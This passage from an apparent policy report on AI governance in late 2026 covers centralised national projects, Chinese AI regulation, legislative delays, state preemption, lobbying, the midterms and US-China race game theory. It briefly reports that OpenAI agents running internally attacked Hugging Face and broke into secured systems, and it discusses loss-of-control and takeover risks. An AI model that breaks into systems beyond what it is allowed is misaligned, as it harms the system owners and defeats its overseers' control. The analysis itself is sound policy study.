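Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. People who worry more about AI escaping human control could reasonably disagree. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the project removes only 2 points and isn't worth the added risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 50%, the project removes 10 points and is clearly worthwhile.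 Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%.

### What the United States has tried

Aschenbrenner predicted that a government project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. By the end of November 2026, the US government had not taken control of frontier AI development, and neither its Genesis Mission nor President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force commands the leading developers. The Genesis Mission, which officials said matched the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, uses AI to speed up scientific research. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the energy department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19, so the programme is spreading AI research among many institutions. The Super Intelligence Force brings together officials from several agencies and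 has 120 days to report on AI risks and possible standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One important difference is that the Manhattan Project did not have to take over an industry that already sold products to millions of people.

The government could also buy part of a company. In July 2026 Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* accused Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting federal stakes in private firms. The US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, without a seat on its board. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the government little control over safety, but a financial reason to want the developer to grow quickly.

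### China's directed competition

China offers a partial test of centralisation. The Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the press, and could probably merge the country's AI developers, but it has let them compete. In early May 2024, DeepSeek released a model priced at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. Within about three weeks, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had also cut their prices. Alibaba cut its prices by as much as 97%, and Baidu made two models free. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi were still releasing rival models in the second half of 2026.

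The Chinese state steers this competition with plans, money and pressure. In 2017 it set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained one of its three board seats. In 2025 the government set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. Some of this steering has unintentionally slowed developers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems then led DeepSeek to return to Nvidia's chips and delayed the model's release.

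Chinese leaders have also decided that some competition is excessive. They call it *neijuan*, or involution, meaning everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. Their campaign against it has concentrated on industries such as solar panels, electric cars and food delivery, where companies often sold at a loss. Since October 2025, a revised competition law has banned online platforms from making merchants sell below cost. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The next month, an official at the national planning agency said China would avoid disorderly competition in AI.

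Xi had reason to ask. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that Chinese investors and local governments had announced more than 500 data centre projects in the previous two years, and that by some local estimates up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. This is a collective action problem within the state, because each province gained by attracting a fashionable industry while the country paid for the duplication. The campaign aims to reduce waste and price-cutting, not to hold back capabilities until safety work catches up. If it succeeds, it may leave the strongest developers with more money to spend on research.

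China's licensing rules have given the state much firmer control over what reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". It requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

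These rules show that a government can control the release of hundreds of models without owning their developers. But they do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A developer could therefore build a dangerous model, or use one to develop its successor, without needing this licence. A government framework published in September 2025 discusses the danger of AI escaping human control, but developers do not have to follow it.

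The licensing rules also became weaker as more agencies became involved. The internet regulator's draft of April 2023 required developers to guarantee that their training data were accurate. The regulator issued the final version with six other agencies, including those responsible for economic planning and technology. That version required only effective steps to improve accuracy and added the exemption for models not offered to the public. A one-party state still has to settle conflicts between safety, political control and growth, and outsiders see little of how it does so.

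China's experience shows that a centralised government may choose to keep its AI developers racing. China hasn't publicly attempted a single national AI project, so its experience isn't evidence of how safe one would be.

### The races that centralisation moves

A single owner would solve the coordination problem among the developers it absorbed and avoid the antitrust problems that a private pause would face. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, so the parts of a merged project could agree to slow down. The merger itself would need approval from the antitrust authorities or a new law.

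Some rivalry would probably return inside the project. In 1952 the US government, which already controlled all American nuclear weapons development, opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. Some scientists and officials had thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Teams in an AI project could likewise compete for chips and for credit for finishing first. A director could restrain them much more easily than companies can restrain one another, if the director preferred caution to speed.

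The race with other countries is harder to end. A national project leaves it in place and may intensify it, and a coalition of democracies would still have China as a rival. Only an authority that included every country able to build frontier AI could end the race, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Centralisation would not automatically remove the harm to the public that competing developers ignore, but a government has more reason than a company to take that harm into account, as long as the people at risk can still remove it from office.

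A compromise would centralise only the most dangerous work. Forethought suggests a project that handles pretraining and safety testing but must share near-frontier models with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, developers could remain separate but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable model. This second design resembles Amodei's proposed law, and would keep more independent experts who could challenge the central body. Both designs would need strong courts and legislatures from the start, because it may be impossible to impose limits on a body that already controls the most powerful AI.

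## Whether democracies can act in time and for the public

A law can restrain a race only if a legislature passes it in time, and it will serve the public only if the companies it covers don't control what it requires. American and European lawmakers have worked on AI for several years, so there is some evidence on both points.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the pace of the technology by estimating the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, it calculated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length grows about 50-fold in 40 months, for example from one minute to 50 minutes. METR has measured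 faster growth since then.

Much of the Act did not apply immediately. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, had to comply from August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Act was originally proposed. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will not apply until August 2028.

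California moved much faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers, in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. METR's measure would have doubled little more than once in that time. But Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it. Counting from that first bill, California took almost 20 months. SB 53 passed quickly partly because it required less of developers. SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and SB 53 contains no such ban.

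Congress has been slower than either. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. By mid-September, none of the pieces had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Any bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

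### Why so many people can say no

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that laws are harder to change the more veto players there are and the more their aims differ. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a change requires. In the United States, a federal law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, and Senate rules let 41 of the 100 senators block most bills.

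Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10 and the current law is at 2. Three veto players have ideals of 4, 6 and 9, and each accepts any change that brings the law closer to its ideal. The most lenient player will accept anything between 2 and 6, and so will the others, so any law in that range can pass. If that player's ideal is 2.5 instead, nothing above 3 can pass. If it is 2 or lower, the law cannot become stricter, even if the other two want it to.

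The same rules protect a strict law once it exists. If the three original players had already agreed on 6, the player whose ideal is 6 would reject any change. A developer deciding whether to invest in safety could then expect the law to last, just as lenders could after England's kings came to need Parliament's consent.

The approvals that slow legislation also filter out mistakes. Suppose a bill needs approval from three legislative bodies, each of which independently approves 80% of good bills and 30% of bad ones. Then 51% of good bills would pass, but fewer than 3% of bad ones. In practice, the bodies share parties, donors and blind spots, so the filter works less well.

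In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill the House had passed. For those who favour state regulation, this showed the value of a second chamber. With only the House, the moratorium would have become law, and California's SB 53 could have been unenforceable from the day the governor signed it. The EU benefited from delay in a different way. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added some. If the EU had moved faster, it would have passed a law that largely missed the frontier developers.

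Waiting to act also carries risks. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes a dilemma that David Collingridge identified about half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control while nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore favoured reversible decisions. Veto players make reversal harder, and blocking a new law doesn't keep the effect of the old one constant as the technology changes. A legislature that did nothing between 2021 and 2026 was allowing much greater risks by the end of that period.

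One way for a legislature to get around its own slowness is to authorise an official to act quickly. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules from Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could then issue an order in days instead of years. But the secretary answers to the president, so a president who opposed regulation could leave the power unused. And the word "imminent" might exclude the danger that a model will help build a more dangerous successor six months later.

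### The contest over state laws

States passed AI laws while Congress debated. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA wants federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

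Companies can reasonably complain if 50 states require 50 different safety reports. But federal preemption helps safety only if the national rule is at least as good as the state laws it replaces, and the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state laws without setting a national standard. The Senate rejected it, and a second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

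President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In March 2026, the White House had asked Congress for preemption, but it opposed a new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026).

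Obernolte and Trahan's draft would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

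The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would still have stopped states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections, Trahan released a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. State laws remain in force after more than a year of attempts to override them, because the same veto players who kept Congress from regulating developers also blocked those attempts.

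### What binds developers now

At the start of December 2026, the main measures aimed at frontier developers stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Could a government use it to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, within the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
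| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | Yes, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill in Congress | Yes |

The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the AI Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market. It does little about models that an American company trains and uses only internally, and OpenAI's agents were running internally when they attacked Hugging Face.

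SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, so the law relies mostly on embarrassment and on what officials learn from the reports. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315.

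The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the federal government's main response so far. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method.

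These are sensible precautions, but the accord does not limit the pace of AI development or penalize a company that ignores it. It might still build trust between rivals if each could see the other's audits. However, auditors report to the board of the company they audit, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

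The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring list some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, which include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents have already broken into secured systems, so if meeting one criterion were enough, a court could find that existing models qualify.

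No regulator or developer has publicly said that one of these laws stopped or delayed the development of a particular frontier model. The closest case involved an older privacy law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. OpenAI could still continue its research. Safety laws may have had small effects that outsiders can't see, such as delaying a launch by a few days for paperwork. Companies that disclosed delays in 2026 said the delays were voluntary.

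This is weak evidence that binding law would fail, because few governments have tried to limit the pace of AI development. California and New York chose to require transparency, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models for only four months. The record does show that legislatures find it much easier to require disclosure than to give an official the power to refuse permission.

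### Whom the rules would serve

The classic reason to distrust such officials is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. A government can do things an industry can't do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry with a lot at stake is better organised to supply both than the public is, as Olson's account of small groups would predict.

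David Sacks and others apply this theory to AI safety rules. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. An opinion column in The New Indian Express adds that if models with certain capabilities need certificates, the companies that already have them keep their lead. The column also claims that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator because they thought it would entrench the top three developers.

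Lawmakers' proposals address the cost of compliance by exempting small companies until they are large enough to pay it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Limiting the pace of development would also hurt the leading companies most. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, the leader would have to wait first, and its rivals could use the time to catch up.

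The column itself notes a weakness in the theory, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them. If its account of the phone calls is right, large companies were also lobbying on both sides. The charge of capture is most convincing against licences, standards that developers write for themselves, and antitrust exemptions, and much less convincing against a rule that holds back whoever is ahead.

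Capture can also mean preventing or weakening regulation, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. This fits the American record better, because the leading developers have avoided any federal limit on what they build but have not obtained a federal licence that keeps rivals out. Common Dreams reports a related accusation from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

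Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, so its record is more mixed than Bullock's criticism suggests. Amodei has also promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that the company will oppose such legislation. He proposes writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it. The company's answer would be better evidence of its position than the essay or the October draft.

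Even an honest agency could serve the industry if it didn't understand the technology. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell what dangers a particular model will pose. An agency that approved models one at a time might therefore give careless companies a "stamp of approval". Opening the tests to outside criticism would reduce this risk, but the tests still couldn't find dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

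### The money on each side

AI companies are spending more on lobbying. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

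Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That was not true of the 2026 elections. Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, and Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal ones, both spent heavily. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

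| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Known winners soon after the election | 10 | 41 |

A narrower count by CNBC, from federal filings up to 20 October, also puts groups that want stronger safeguards slightly ahead, with about $39 million to Leading the Future's $34 million (UA.News, *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*). The win rates are weak evidence of either network's influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, finds that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to closely contested general elections.

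Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost 39% to 35%. The race may have hurt the winning side later. Many OpenAI employees objected afterwards to support for Leading the Future from Greg Brockman, the company's president, and he cancelled a planned donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

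These cases suggest that money can't easily buy support for a position voters dislike. The industry paid for much of both campaigns, which is more worrying. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. People who want much stricter rules than Anthropic does, such as supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill, had no network of this size.

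Money also has more effect when it is spent to stop a law than to pass one, because opponents of a bill need to win over only one veto player and supporters need them all. If a lobby has a 20% chance of persuading each of four veto players to block a bill, and each decides independently, it has a 59% chance of stopping the bill. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded the group's opponents that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

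### What voters were voting about

The midterms of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one. Other accounts of the poll describe the question as being about "AI and data centers", so the combined 56% may include both people worried about electricity bills and people worried about losing control of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

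Most people who explain why they oppose data centres mention local effects. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. In their own words, 28% of respondents raised the environment, 15% noise and other effects on daily life, and 10% the cost of water and electricity. Only 13% said they generally distrusted AI or its industry. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio.

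Those measures could limit the growth of computing power more than any safety law has so far. But a company can build in another state, and a construction ban applies equally to careful and careless developers. These results don't show that voters had a view on evaluators, capability thresholds or waiting periods.

Earlier research gives some reason to expect voters to react mainly to harm they can see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters would find it even harder to reward a government for preventing an AI catastrophe, because they might never know that its efforts had worked.

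Concern is broader in surveys that ask directly about AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. CNBC found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. That puts a majority closer to Sanders and Casar than to the White House. But people can support a pause in a survey without caring enough to base their vote on it. Concern also grew during a year of AI-enabled hacking, and it might fall in a year with fewer attacks.

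So the elections look more like a reaction to visible grievances than a judgement on how to govern frontier AI. They could still correct policy, because voters can punish politicians for inaction without designing a rule themselves. The elections also changed who will write the rules. Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Trahan's revised bill would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, which probably few people had in mind when they voted against a data centre.

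Congress is still acting on the more visible problems first. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for households against the energy costs of data centres, which Shelley Moore Capito and other senators had introduced in September. The FRONTIER Act was then still in a House committee. From January, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills. They would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House to override a veto. Unless Trump or enough Republicans change their minds, the strictest binding rules on American developers will probably come from the states and the EU until at least January 2029.

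## Whether restraint at home survives rivalry with China

California, New York and the EU can't slow down AI development in China. Critics of pacing therefore object that if a democracy restrains its own developers, it gives the lead to an authoritarian rival. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in 2025 that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues quote his argument and try to show that it does not always hold.

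The objection has four premises: China is close enough behind to take the lead, it would keep going if the United States slowed down, leading would bring a decisive gain, and neither country could check whether the other was keeping an agreement. For a short delay, the first premise matters most, because a rival two years behind can't exploit a three-month pause.

### How much delay the lead would cover

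The best measurement is still Epoch AI's, which puts Chinese developers an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. They also rank behind on Artificial Analysis' index. Anthropic describes Chinese developers as "not far behind" in model intelligence and says that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in both claims.

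According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A seven-month lead would cover two of the 90-day waiting periods Amodei wants, or three of 60 days. A four-month lead would cover one of 90 days or two of 60. Anthropic's six-week delay would use about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But 90-day waits over six generations of models could total far more than the average lead.

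Chinese developers may make some of their progress by training on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. If so, slower progress in American models would slow them too, and the lead may last longer than this suggests. The lead may also be shorter, because outsiders can compare only the models that companies release.

### What each side expects of the other

Some evidence supports the second premise, that China would not slow down. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But when Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).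 Neither Wu's plan nor Xi's words show what China would do if the United States offered to slow down.

A Chinese official could make the same objection to Chinese restraint, and would have better evidence for it. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that in September Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI and would "only encourage" the technology. As in Tan's model, both governments will race if each assumes it cannot change the other's determination to race.

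The third premise is that leading brings a decisive gain. Amodei fears that China could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and that a country can have the best model while its rival uses AI in more factories and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack, and if it lasts beyond the next model release.

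If a lead were decisive, racing would be more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply greater risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. A state that expects permanent defeat has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

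### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues try to identify when two self-interested states would slow down AI development. They work mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on superintelligence, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses avoids this risk but gives up 0.15 units of capability. It can still win, so a "pause" in the model is closer to careful development than to stopping.

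Four quantities determine what the states do:

- the capability gap, Δ, between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 if the loser does equally well to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, *C*, where a safe victory is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes it less certain that the more capable state will win

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/*σ*</sup>). If its lead Δ is 0.2, *σ* is 0.1 and the winner takes everything, the leader has an 88% chance of winning. If it pauses while the laggard races, its effective lead shrinks to 0.05 and its chance of winning falls to 62%.

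Now suppose losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good, so *C* is 2. Winning a race is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55, to the winner, and the loser of a race expects to lose 0.30 because it shares in any catastrophe. Their expected payoffs are:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Leader 0.88, laggard 0.12 | Leader 0.51, laggard 0.21 |
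| Leader races | Leader 0.53, laggard −0.26 | Leader 0.45, laggard −0.20 |

In the case that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is close to the situation that critics of restraint fear, but in this example the leader should still pause. Pausing alone reduces the leader's chance of winning, but it also cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because the careful state will probably still win.

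Other costs and gaps produce the other three cases:

| Cost of losing control | Capability gap | Result | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Both race | Preemption |
| 2 | 0.2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Subversion |
| 4 | 0.2 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |
| 2 | 0 | Each pauses if it is confident the other will | Trust |

Trust is an assurance game, so inspections and credible promises could be enough to stop the race. They would not be enough in Subversion, because the laggard wants to race even when it is sure the leader will pause. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard joins the pause only once *C* exceeds about 3.6.

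The New Indian Express columnist calls Amodei's September essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China won't stop and relies on chip controls to keep it behind. In the columnist's reading of the model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. The formulas support this, but they also show why Amodei might want the controls. If controls widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.5, the laggard would still race, but a leader that paused would have a 97% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from about 6% to 0.4%.

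Sharing the prize would change the laggard's choice more effectively. If the loser of a safe race kept half the prize, so that *W* was 0.5, the laggard would pause once *C* exceeded about 1.3. Both states would then pause in the example where *C* is 2. American leaders have instead described a winner-take-all race. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China led.

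In the model, each state makes only one choice, and both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Real governments can change course when they see a rival speed up, and they may disagree about the danger. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a Moral Weights article about their work, the researchers say that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. They believe this is changing, but their evidence is mostly Western surveys, open letters and new safety institutes. In Subversion, the outcome depends on how worried the laggard is, which American opinion polls don't measure.

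### Keeping a lead through chip controls

The United States already limits the chips that Chinese companies can buy. In November, Bessent said that the most advanced chip they could get a licence for was still Nvidia's H200. He also said that American developers had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

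Chip controls don't require China's consent, which makes them much easier to start than a treaty. If Anthropic is right that computing power is the main constraint on Chinese developers, they may also preserve some of the time that pacing would use up. But controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to develop their own, although he thought they were probably many years behind.

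Controls also make cooperation harder. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

A lead also reduces the risk only if someone uses it to improve safety. The Trump administration wants to preserve the lead but has not proposed using any of it to slow down. Without a rule that limits the pace at home, the controls might just let American developers race one another with a larger lead over China.

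### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, at first with cyberattacks and possibly with physical attacks on data centres. If each side could carry out this threat, neither would expect a rush for dominance to succeed.

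This requires good intelligence, though not trust or inspectors. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making such an attempt, and that spies would detect a real attempt 80% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. True alarms would then occur in 4% of years and false ones in 9.5%, so about 70% of alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that wasn't making an attempt, and the rival might respond with force.

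Sabotage also becomes less useful if developers spread their work across many sites or need less computing power to make progress. It may work best as a penalty for breaking an agreement, since inspectors could then reduce false alarms.

### What outsiders can count

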